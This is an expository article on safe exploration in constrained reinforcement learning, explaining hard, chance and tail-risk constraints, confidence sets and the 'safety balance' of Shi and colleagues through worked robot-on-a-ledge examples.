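# Safety balance and the worst-case transition in constrained reinforcement learning with uncertain dynamics

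## What does it mean to explore safely when the dynamics are unknown?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent, or learner) improves its behaviour by acting and observing the results. Ordinarily, the agent can make mistakes and learn from them. In safe exploration, it must respect a safety limit from its first action onwards, usually without knowing exactly where its actions lead. The standard examples are power grids, cars, robots and drug dosing, where one error can do irreparable damage. The agent therefore needs some measure of how much room it has to try new things. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) uses a measure called the safety balance, which is the safety limit minus the cost of behaviour already known to be safe, minus an allowance for how much the cost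 can vary with the next state.

### States, actions and the transition kernel

A robot might carry parcels across a raised platform with an unguarded ledge along one side. Its state is the cell it stands on, and its actions are steps in four directions. The floor is slippery, so a step does not always end where the robot aimed. A step along the row beside the ledge ends in the intended cell with probability 0.95 and over the ledge with probability 0.05. The transition kernel is the full collection of such probabilities, for every state and action. It is written $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. "Dynamics" is a looser word for the same thing.

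The possible next states of a state and action, also known as the support, are all those with non-zero probability:

$$\mathcal{S}_h(s,a) = \{s' : P_h(s' \mid s,a) > 0\}.$$

A step along the ledge has two possible outcomes, and it would still have two if the chance of a fall were one in a million.

The robot works in episodes of $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon, and returns to its starting cell after each episode. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action for every state and step. Each step brings a reward, here for delivering parcels, and a cost between 0 and 1 that measures danger. In this example, the cost is 0 in the middle of the platform, 0.5 for landing in the row beside the ledge and 1 for going over. After a fall, the cost is 0 for the rest of the episode.

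A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition kernel and a reward. Adding costs and limits on them makes it a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can within the limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces this framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. One could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward, but Kushwaha and colleagues point out that somebody then has to tune the weights, and nothing guarantees that the limits hold. For example, a large enough reward for delivering a parcel might outweigh the cost of a fall.

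### Three kinds of safety requirement

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to define "within the limits", of which three matter most here. In what follows, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$, $\xi$ is the budget for a whole episode, and $\bar c$ is the limit on a single step. We omit discounting, which gives later costs less weight.

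A limit on expected total cost constrains the average over many episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\Big] \le \xi.$$

A limit on total cost that holds with probability one constrains each episode separately:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h \le \xi\Big] = 1.$$

An instantaneous hard constraint applies to every single step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c_h \le \bar c\,\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every } h.$$

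The differences show up if the robot can take a two-step shortcut past the ledge. The first step always lands in the row beside the ledge and costs 0.5. The second moves along that row and costs 0.5 with probability 0.95 or 1, for a fall, with probability 0.05. The rest of the trip adds no cost. The expected total is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 1.025$, so an expected-cost budget of 1.1 permits the shortcut, although one trip in twenty ends in a fall. If the same budget must hold with probability one, the shortcut is not allowed, because a trip with a fall costs 1.5. Raising that budget to 1.5 permits the shortcut again, even though the robot still sometimes falls. A hard limit of 0.5 per step rules it out however unlikely a fall is, because a fall costs 1.

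Limits on expected cost are the most common in the literature, largely because they have the same mathematical form as the reward. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, judge them insufficient in many scenarios. Kushwaha and colleagues list the torque on a robot's joints, the distance to the next car, the dose given to a patient and the voltage on a grid. Any of these can cause harm in a single moment even if its average is acceptable. However, Wachi and colleagues note that requirements that hold with probability one usually leave the agent with less reward.

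Shi and colleagues work with the instantaneous hard constraint, in a form where the cost depends on where the agent lands as well as on what it does:

$$c_h(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \le \bar c.$$

When the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to choose an action before it knows how unsafe the action is, and has to judge the action by the worst next state it could lead to.

### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

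The final policy can meet any of these limits even if earlier policies broke them hundreds of times during training. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety only after convergence, when learning has settled on a final policy, from those that also guarantee it during training. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) reserve the term "safe exploration" for the stricter requirement that every policy tried during training be safe. In their setting, the agent cannot avoid an accident by stopping just before it, because an interaction, once begun, runs until the task is finished.

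A robot has to be safe throughout learning if it learns on the real platform, or continues learning there after starting in simulation. If it learns entirely in a faithful simulator, its falls happen in software, and only the final policy has to be safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) say that poor performance is tolerable while the agent learns, but poor safety is not.

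Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) take a middle course in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*. They set a limit at each step and let the learner exceed it during exploration, but they bound the sum of the excesses. Staying under the limit at one step cannot offset an excess at another. Their worst-case bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes allow about ten times as much total violation. The average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, though the total may keep rising. That could be acceptable if a violation means a scraped bumper, whereas Shi and colleagues allow no violation at all.

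### Why the learner must know something beforehand

An agent with no prior knowledge cannot meet that standard even in its first episode. For example, a robot might start on one of two platforms that look identical from the starting cell, one with a ledge to the left and the other with a ledge to the right. It must step left or right. Each platform has a perfectly safe policy, but the robot can only learn which platform it is on by stepping. Whatever it does, even if it chooses at random, it has at least an even chance of falling on at least one of the platforms.

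*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) has a similar but broader result. In sufficiently difficult environments, exploration will accidentally destroy or incapacitate agents that are guaranteed to eventually become optimal.

Researchers therefore give the learner some prior knowledge, often a seed safe policy, which is behaviour known to be safe before learning begins. Shi and colleagues assume a "seed safe subgraph", the states and actions that such a policy can visit, together with their costs. They suggest that existing strategies or low-reward trials can supply it. Wendl and colleagues obtain cautious starting policies from recorded data or simulators. The benefit of a seed policy is clearest in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which studies limits on expected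 cost. A learner that knows a policy strictly inside the limit can, with high probability, avoid all violation. If it knows only that such a policy exists and what its expected cost is, the paper guarantees only that total violation stays below a fixed bound however long learning lasts. This total lets cautious episodes offset high-cost ones.

The agent can also start with a rough model. Yang and colleagues use an uncertain model, which assigns to each state and action a set of possible next states instead of a single one. They call the model well-calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. Then, if every state in the set is safe, the true next state is safe too, even though the agent does not know which one it is.

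A seed policy is not enough, since a robot that knows only one safe route can only repeat it. To explore further, the robot must use what it learned in places it has visited to infer which other places are safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a Mars rover that knows how its moves work but not how safe the terrain is. They assume a known limit on how fast safety changes with distance. If a visited spot scores at least 0.9, the safety threshold is 0.6 and the score can fall by at most 0.1 per metre, then everywhere within three metres is safe, including places the rover has not visited. The rover may go there if it also has a certified way in and a certified way back. Yang and colleagues prove that some such continuity assumption is necessary, because without one, data from inside the safe region never enlarge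 it. Shi and colleagues instead rely on a linear model and make the further strong assumption that the learner knows in advance the possible next states of every action, though not their probabilities.

### Chance and ignorance

The robot on the platform is uncertain about its next cell for two different reasons. The floor is slippery, so even an engineer who knew the kernel exactly could not predict the next step. That is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. The robot also does not know how slippery the floor is, and that is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues separate the two in one line:

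$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t,$$

where the noise $\omega_t$ is chance and the learner's ignorance concerns the function $f$. As Frauenknecht and colleagues put it, chance is a property of the environment, while ignorance vanishes in the limit of infinite data. If the robot slips on 5% of its steps, its estimate of that rate has a standard error of about two percentage points after 100 steps and 0.2 points after 10,000. It goes on slipping on 5% of its steps throughout.

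More data can't always remove ignorance about the dynamics. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a source of error called model inadequacy, in which assumptions built into a model make even its best version wrong. A robot whose model treats the whole floor as equally slippery will never represent one wet patch correctly, however many steps it records.

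### Confidence sets and the promise of "1 − p"

To act on partial knowledge, a learner keeps a confidence set: all the models that the data have not ruled out, built so that the true one is among them with high probability. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, build one for the transition kernel by counting. Let $n$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $\hat P$ be the fraction of those times that $s'$ followed. The set keeps every kernel whose probability for $s'$ lies within

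$$\sqrt{\frac{4\hat P(1-\hat P)L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n}$$

of $\hat P$. Here $L$ is the logarithm of $2SAHK/\delta$, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $K$ episodes and a small number $\delta$ that the designer picks. The true kernel then stays in the set through all $K$ episodes with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

With 20 cells, 4 actions, a million episodes of 10 steps and $\delta = 0.025$, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. If the robot has fallen on 5% of 1,000 steps along the ledge, the set allows any fall rate up to about 23%. After 100,000 steps at the same observed rate, the range is roughly 4.2% to 5.8%. The early range is so wide because the guarantee has to cover every state, action and episode at once.

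Safety guarantees take the same form. Shi and colleagues prove that, for any $p$ between 0 and 1, their algorithm satisfies the hard constraint at all steps of all episodes with probability $1-p$. This is much stronger than keeping the risk small at each step. A robot with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of violation per step has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 1,000 ten-step episodes without a violation. As long as the learner's estimates are within their error bounds, it takes only actions whose every possible next state respects the limit. The $p$ covers the case where unlucky observations lead to bounds that exclude the true values. All of this depends on the seed policy and the linear model being right. Liu and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, that with high probability every policy's *expected* cost stays within budget, though single episodes may still exceed it.

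### Pessimism, optimism and regret

The learner usually judges safety and reward using different models from its confidence set. It is pessimistic about safety, which it judges by the worst plausible value, and optimistic about reward, which it judges by the best plausible value. Optimism about reward draws it towards actions it knows little about. Optimism about safety as well would be dangerous because, as Bura and colleagues explain, a policy can respect the limit under the most favourable model in the set and break it under the true one.

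In the shortcut example with an expected-cost budget of 1.1, the shortcut's expected cost is $1 + q/2$, where $q$ is the chance of a fall. If $q$ could be as high as 0.23, the pessimistic estimate is about 1.12, so the learner can't take the shortcut on every trip, even though the true expected cost is 1.025. It can still take the shortcut on nine trips out of ten and a cost-free detour on the tenth, for a pessimistic average of about 1.01, and so collect the data that will eventually show the shortcut is within budget. A hard constraint rules out this way of learning because a single fall breaks the limit, however rarely the learner takes the shortcut.

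What caution costs is measured by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best safe policy. Over $K$ episodes,

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*} - V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where $V^{*}$ is the expected reward per episode of the best safe policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy used in episode $k$. If the best safe route earns 8 per episode and the seed policy earns 5, a robot that never leaves the seed policy is perfectly safe and loses 3 every time, forever. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than $K$, often like $\sqrt{K}$, so that the average loss per episode tends to zero. Too much pessimism can postpone this for a long time. When Bura and colleagues implemented the algorithm of Liu and colleagues that starts from a known safe policy, it fell back on that policy for long stretches, and regret kept growing in proportion to $K$ for many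 episodes despite a proven $\sqrt{K}$ bound. That bound also has the gap between the limit and the seed policy's cost in its denominator, so a seed policy that runs close to the limit makes for a weaker guarantee. The safety balance is the counterpart of this gap for hard constraints, with the uncertainty about the next state taken off as well.

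## Why must the guarantee cover the least favourable next state?

The agent has to act before it knows which state it will reach, so a limit that must hold at every step has to hold for every state that could follow.

### Unsafe actions and unsafe states

Shi and colleagues turn this into two definitions. An action $a$ is unsafe in state $s$ at step $h$ if at least one possible next state would break the limit:

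$$\max_{s' \in \mathcal{S}_h(s,a)} c_h(s,a,s') > \bar c.$$

A state is unsafe if every action available there is unsafe:

$$\min_{a}\; \max_{s' \in \mathcal{S}_h(s,a)} c_h(s,a,s') > \bar c.$$

The maximum is over the states where the agent might land, which it can't control, and the minimum is over the actions it can choose. On the platform, with a limit of 0.5 per step, a step along the row beside the ledge is unsafe because it can end in a fall, which has a cost of 1. If a step away from the ledge can only end in the middle of the platform or back in the same row, its highest cost is 0.5, so the row is not an unsafe state as long as the robot's next move is inwards.

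The order of the minimum and the maximum matters. Suppose a gust may come from the left or the right, and the robot can brace against only one. The robot could brace correctly if it knew which gust was coming, but it has to brace before the gust arrives, so neither choice guarantees safety.

An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state, so the definitions are useful only if some outcomes are impossible. Shi and colleagues point out that if the agent could end up in an unsafe state from anywhere, no algorithm could respect the constraint. They therefore avoid a popular linear model of transitions, in which every state is eventually reachable from every other, and use the linear mixture model instead.

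### Why one step is not enough

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away. If its brakes slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so no action can prevent a crash even though the car has not hit anything yet. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) attributes such cases to limited actuation (limits on what the controls can do) and to how a system behaves over long periods.

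The same thing can happen on the platform if a plank one cell wide sticks out over the edge. Landing on the plank has a cost of 0.5, which is within the limit, but any step from it, even back towards the platform, might end in a fall. The step onto the plank therefore passes the test for actions but leaves the robot in a state where every action fails it. Shi and colleagues give a similar example, in which an action breaks no limit at step 3 but leads to a state at step 4 from which every choice ends in an unsafe state at step 5. Earlier work on hard constraints with random transitions had assumed that only actions could be unsafe, never states, so there was always a safe way to continue and an algorithm could check each step separately.

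Once states can be unsafe, an action has to meet two conditions:

$$\max_{s' \in \mathcal{S}_h(s,a)} c_h(s,a,s') \le \bar c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{S}_h(s,a) \subseteq \mathcal{S}^{\text{safe}}_{h+1}.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}^{\text{safe}}_{h+1}$ contains the states in which at least one action meets both conditions at the next step. Because the definition at each step depends on the safe states one step later, an algorithm can start at the last step and work backwards. The definition rules out the step onto the plank and any cell where every action might lead to the plank. The min-max definition would allow such a cell because it covers only one step ahead.

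The second condition covers all possible next states. If each step has two possible outcomes, a ten-step episode can follow up to 1,024 paths, and the agent needs a safe continuation on every one.

### What a limit on the average permits

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) compared two limits on the damage an agent does in an episode. One requires the damage to be at most 5 with probability one, and the other requires only the expected damage to be at most 5. The agent repeatedly faces the same choice. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to that choice, while going right ends the episode.

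The best policy under the first limit goes left five times and then right. For the second, Castellano and colleagues use a policy without memory, which goes left with the same probability $p$ every time. It suffers exactly $n$ units of damage with probability $p^n(1-p)$, so its expected damage is $p/(1-p)$. Setting this equal to 5 gives $p = 5/6$. Damage exceeds 5 whenever the agent goes left at least six times in a row, which has probability

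$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 0.33.$$

About a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and about 13% exceed 10. One episode in six ends immediately, with no damage and no reward.

Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so the stricter limit doesn't reduce average reward here. In a second version of the experiment, going left does damage only 60% of the time. Each policy then averages about 8.3, but the policy for the strict limit always earns at least 5, while the randomising policy earns less than 5 in about 43% of episodes.

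The comparison makes the strict limit look slightly better than it is. Going left exactly five times also has an expected damage of 5, so the limit on the average permits that policy too, but gives no reason to prefer it. The steady policy also has to count the damage so far. Without memory, the only way never to exceed 5 is to go right at once, which earns nothing.

### Ignorance adds outcomes to guard against

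So far, we have assumed that the possible next states are known. Suppose instead that the robot has taken the same step 100 times and never fallen, so its estimated kernel gives a fall probability of zero. If the true fall rate is 1%, a run of 100 clean steps still happens about 37% of the time, and a guarantee proved for the estimated kernel need not hold on the real floor. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it is hard to distinguish a next state that the agent rarely reaches from one that does not exist.

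The true kernel could be any kernel in the confidence set, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them, including kernels with outcomes that the learner has never seen. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build their set with this in mind. They keep a candidate kernel $p$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, p) \le \frac{(d_0-1)\ln(n+1) + \ln(SA/\zeta)}{n}.$$

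The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $p$ fits the observed frequencies $\hat P$. On the right, $n$ is the number of samples for each state and action, $d_0$ is the largest number of possible next states, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\zeta$ is the permitted probability that the set excludes the true dynamics. If all $n$ samples ended in the same cell and $p$ assigns probability $q$ to a fall, the divergence is $-\ln(1-q)$, which is small when $q$ is small. If $p$ and $\hat P$ were swapped, the divergence would be infinite for any $q$ above zero, and the set would exclude every unseen outcome after a single sample.

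With 20 cells, 4 actions, two possible next states per step and 95% confidence, the fall rate could still be as high as 11% after 100 steps without a fall. The limit drops to 1.4% after 1,000 such steps and 0.17% after 10,000. It never reaches zero, so counting alone can show that a fall is rare but can't satisfy a hard constraint, which requires that a fall be impossible. This is why Shi and colleagues assume that the learner knows the possible next states in advance. If the learner overlooks a dangerous state that can occur, it will eventually enter that state, and if it guards against one that can't occur, it may never take the best action.

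### The case against so much caution

One objection to a worst-case rule is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) argues that rare events with huge consequences enlarge the set of outcomes to guard against, which makes policies too conservative and possibly ineffective. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) also warns of overly pessimistic policies.

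*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which caution lowers reward. One route earns 3 at a cost of 3, two others each earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the cost limit is 4. If every trip must stay within the limit, only the first route is allowed, and the reward is 3. A policy that takes the higher-cost routes on a fifth of its trips earns an average of 4, and its expected cost is still under the limit. Taking them on half of all trips would raise the average reward to 5.5, with an expected cost exactly at the limit.

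The problem is worse if the noise has no upper bound. Under a normal distribution, a push can be arbitrarily large, so even standing still in the middle of the platform could end in a fall. Every state is then unsafe, and no policy satisfies the constraint. The designer has to accept some risk, and can limit either how often failures occur or how bad the worst episodes are.

### Limiting the probability of a violation

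A chance constraint sets a maximum probability of violation. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The limit $\delta$ applies to the whole episode. A shortcut that ends in a fall on 5% of trips passes with $\delta = 0.05$ and fails with $\delta = 0.01$. With $\delta = 0$, only policies that never leave the safe set pass.

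Chance constraints are hard to optimise because the probability depends on the whole path and does not split into a sum of costs for each step. Wachi and colleagues describe a common workaround. The probability of visiting any unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so keeping that expected number below $\delta$ is enough to satisfy the constraint. However, this limit can be stricter than necessary. If a robot that strays always spends ten steps in unsafe states, the workaround counts ten visits and requires the probability of straying to stay below $\delta/10$ rather than $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that this cumulative limit is sufficient for the chance constraint but not equivalent to it.

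Lu and Yi tested how much this kind of substitute loses on a simulated battery in a standard 14-bus test power grid. The discounted total of line overloads could exceed a threshold with a probability of at most 15%. The substitute enforces this by capping the expected total at 15% of the threshold, since by Markov's inequality the chance of exceeding the threshold is at most the expected total divided by the threshold. The best policy under the direct chance constraint earned 4.464, and the best under the substitute earned 4.455, only 0.2% less. The difference in the data needed was much larger. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained learner returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, while the learner using the substitute returned none at any tested size up to 10,000. Both learners could sample freely from a simulator, so the test gives little evidence about staying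 safe while collecting data.

Very small values of $\delta$ make a chance constraint hard to test and hard to learn. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than one episode in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive episodes without one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) says that methods that learn from a yes-or-no violation signal need many samples because the signal is sparse, and become unstable as the violation probability shrinks. A chance constraint on total cost also counts an episode slightly over the limit the same as one at a hundred times the limit.

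### Limiting the worst tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take the size of the excess into account. For a fraction $\alpha$, it is the average cost of the worst $\alpha$ of episodes. In the notation for continuous costs,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big],$$

where $F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cost that only a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed, known as the value at risk. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. For the randomising agent in the experiment by Castellano and colleagues, the mean damage is 5 but the worst tenth of episodes average 17.6. For the steady agent both figures are 5.

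If CVaR is within the limit, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most $\alpha$, so a tail limit also works as a cautious substitute for a chance constraint. But CVaR is still an average over the worst outcomes. On the platform, the two-step shortcut has a cost of 1.5 on the 5% of trips that end in a fall and 1 on the rest. The worst tenth of trips therefore averages 1.25, and a tail limit of 1.3 would allow one fall in every twenty trips.

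Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built a learning algorithm around such a limit. The name stands for "Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic", but "worst case" here means the worst tail and not the worst possible next state. The algorithm learns the mean $Q$ and variance $V$ of the future cost of each action and treats that cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula for the tail. For the worst tenth it comes to

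$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \approx Q + 1.755\sqrt{V}.$$

The WCSAC paper tests its method on a simulated robot that incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hazardous area, with a limit of 15 per episode. A standard method that controls only the mean cost met the limit on average, at 14.3 over 300 test runs, but the worst tenth of those runs averaged 141.8 and accounted for nearly all of the cost. WCSAC, set to control the worst tenth, reduced that average to 14.3. Its average return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for the standard method and −20.10 for random behaviour, so the extra safety lowered the return only slightly. These results describe the finished policies. The paper acknowledges that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly satisfy the constraint during early learning.

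Later results are more mixed. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that costs in the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. When they tried four kinds of stricter constraint on a navigation task crowded with hazards, return fell towards zero while tail costs were still far above the budget. Several methods did control tail costs on tasks where simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and WCSAC succeeded on two of four. They observed this control only where a policy could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding, though they stress that this is a pattern in eight tasks, not a proven condition.

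### When each standard is the right one

A limit on every possible next state suits harms that no later success can make up for, such as a blackout or a crash. But it also requires that outcomes have bounds and that someone knows them, for example that a robot can slip by at most one cell. Chen and Paternain note that guarantees for every state require assumptions specific to the system. If those assumptions are false, the guarantee is false too, and a chance constraint better describes what the designer can promise. Tail limits make most sense for damage that varies in size and that someone can repair or pay for, such as worn joints or scraped bumpers.

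The number of repetitions also matters. A risk of one fall in 10,000 trips means about one fall in three years for a single robot that makes ten trips a day, and one fall a day for a fleet of a thousand such robots.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by treating the least likely next states as impossible and applying the worst-case test to the rest. If the neglected outcomes have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance of meeting any of them in $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most $HK\varepsilon$. For a million ten-step episodes and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, this bound is 1%. However, the designer needs good grounds for such a small $\varepsilon$, and 10,000 steps without a fall lowered the bound on the fall rate only to 0.17%.

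## What is the safety balance, and how does uncertainty about the next state shrink it?

A robot that knows one safe route can try other things only if that route leaves some room under the cost limit. If the limit is 0.6 and the route's known cost is 0.2, the room appears to be 0.4, but it is smaller if the cost also depends on where the robot lands.

### The margin when only actions can be unsafe

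Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a simpler problem, in which the cost $c_h(s,a)$ depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. Every state has at least one safe action, and the learner knows one of them in advance, together with its cost $c_h^0(s)$. The margin is the limit minus that known cost:

$$m = \bar c - c_h^0(s).$$

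A learner that knows the action is safe but doesn't know its cost can repeat it until it has estimated the margin well enough. For a run of a million episodes, the paper's formula gives about 2,500 to 9,800 repetitions if the margin is 0.3, and nine times as many if it is 0.1.

The margin matters because the learner moves towards unfamiliar actions gradually. Suppose the known action is to drive slowly, the best action is to drive fast, and the cost rises linearly with speed. The fast action is in fact safe, so its true cost is at most $\bar c$, but the learner's pessimistic estimate may exceed the true cost by up to $\ell$. At a speed that is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from slow to fast, the pessimistic cost is at most

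$$(1-\alpha)\,c_h^0 + \alpha\,(\bar c + \ell),$$

which stays within the limit as long as

$$\alpha \le \frac{m}{m+\ell}.$$

If $m$ and $\ell$ are both 0.3, the robot can go halfway to the fast speed. When more data reduce $\ell$ to 0.03, it can go 91% of the way. A robot with a margin $m$ of 0.05 can go 14% of the way when $\ell$ is 0.3 and 63% when $\ell$ is 0.03. Both robots approach the best action as $\ell$ shrinks, but the one with the smaller margin needs better estimates to get equally far.

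This only works if there are actions in between. In *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car at an intersection, which can either drive slowly and let the traffic pass or accelerate hard and merge first, with no gradual path between the two. Their algorithm starts with small variations on the known action, and they prove a guarantee for such cases by instead making an assumption about the actions close to the known one and close to the limit. They also point out that only the difference between the limit and the known cost matters, so a limit of 0.6 with a known cost of 0.3 is equivalent to a limit of 0.3 with a known cost of zero.

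A margin can only be measured from a known safe action. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume only that each state has some safe action, which the learner has to find. Early in training, their algorithm deliberately explores actions that may be unsafe. Their regret bound does not depend on a margin, but some violations are unavoidable, and the bound on total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

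### The linear mixture model

Shi and colleagues let the cost depend on the next state as well. A known safe cost then tells the learner less, because the same action might cost 0.2 on one occasion and 0.3 on another. To relate the costs of different transitions, they use a linear mixture model. Each transition, from state $s$ through action $a$ to next state $s'$, has a list of $d$ known numbers called its features, $\phi(s,a,s')$. Its cost is a weighted sum of those features, and so is its probability:

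$$c_h(s,a,s') = \langle \gamma_h, \phi(s,a,s') \rangle, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \mu_h, \phi(s,a,s') \rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add the results". The learner doesn't know the weight vectors $\gamma_h$ and $\mu_h$, but it knows the features and an upper bound $L$ on the length of each vector.

The word "mixture" comes from the transition probabilities. As *Learning Stochastic Shortest Path with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) explains, the model treats the true kernel as a blend of known basis kernels. For example, an engineer might have one model of the platform for a dry floor, where a step along the ledge ends in a fall 1% of the time, and another for a wet floor, where it does so 21% of the time. A floor that behaves like 80% of the first and 20% of the second gives a fall rate of

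$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.21 = 0.05.$$

The features of a transition are its probabilities under the two models, and the unknown weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A robot that estimates these weights in one corner of the platform can use them everywhere else. Similarly, a few weights determine the cost of every transition, including those the robot has never made.

### How much the cost can vary with the next state

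Suppose an action can lead to either $s'$ or $s''$. In the linear model, the difference between the two costs depends only on the difference between the two sets of features:

$$c_h(s,a,s') - c_h(s,a,s'') = \langle \gamma_h,\; \phi(s,a,s') - \phi(s,a,s'') \rangle.$$

The learner doesn't know $\gamma_h$, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such a product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Since the length of $\gamma_h$ is at most $L$,

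$$|c_h(s,a,s') - c_h(s,a,s'')| \le L\,\|\phi(s,a,s') - \phi(s,a,s'')\|_2.$$

The next-state spread is the largest value that the right-hand side takes anywhere in the problem:

$$\Delta_\phi(c) = \max_{h,s,a}\; \max_{x,\,y \,\in\, \mathcal{S}_h(s,a)} L\,\|\phi(s,a,x) - \phi(s,a,y)\|_2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are any two possible next states of the same action.

Suppose, ignoring transition probabilities, that the cost has two features, closeness to the ledge and the robot's tilt. The true weights are 0.3 and 0.4, so the weight vector has length 0.5, and $L$ is also 0.5. If one of two possible next states is 0.12 higher in closeness and 0.16 higher in tilt than the other, their features are 0.2 apart. The bound is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and the true difference in cost is also $0.3 \times 0.12 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.1$. If one state is instead 0.16 higher in closeness but 0.12 lower in tilt,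 the features are still 0.2 apart and the bound is still 0.1, but the two costs are equal. A learner that doesn't know the weights has to allow for a difference of 0.1 in both cases.

The spread is zero if every action has only one possible next state. Once the features and $L$ are given, the spread doesn't depend on how likely each next state is, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

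### The current, future and overall balance

In the setting of Shi and colleagues, the learner knows the cost of one safe transition at each step of the seed policy, written $c_h^0$. The same action may lead to other states, where the cost could be higher by as much as the next-state spread. Subtracting both from the limit leaves the current safety balance at step $h$:

$$\bar c - c_h^0 - \Delta_\phi(c).$$

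The agent also has to stay safe later in the episode, and the seed policy may run closer to the limit there. The future balance therefore uses the largest seed cost from this step on:

$$\bar c - \max_{h \le h' \le H} c_{h'}^0 - \Delta_\phi(c).$$

At the first step, this maximum covers the whole episode. The result is the overall balance, which is the quantity that appears in the paper's main results:

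$$\Delta_c = \bar c - \max_{1 \le h \le H} c_h^0 - \Delta_\phi(c).$$

Take an episode of three steps with a limit of 0.6, seed costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and a next-state spread of 0.1.

| Step | Seed cost | Current balance | Future balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The overall balance is 0.2, because of the second step. If the seed policy were more cautious at that step, with a cost of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the overall balance would rise to 0.3. More caution at the third step would not change it.

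If the floor is less predictable and the spread rises to 0.25, the three current balances fall to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25. The overall balance falls by three quarters, to 0.05, even though the seed policy and the limit are unchanged. With a spread of 0.3, the overall balance is zero, and the theory no longer gives a bound on regret because the balance is in the bound's denominator.

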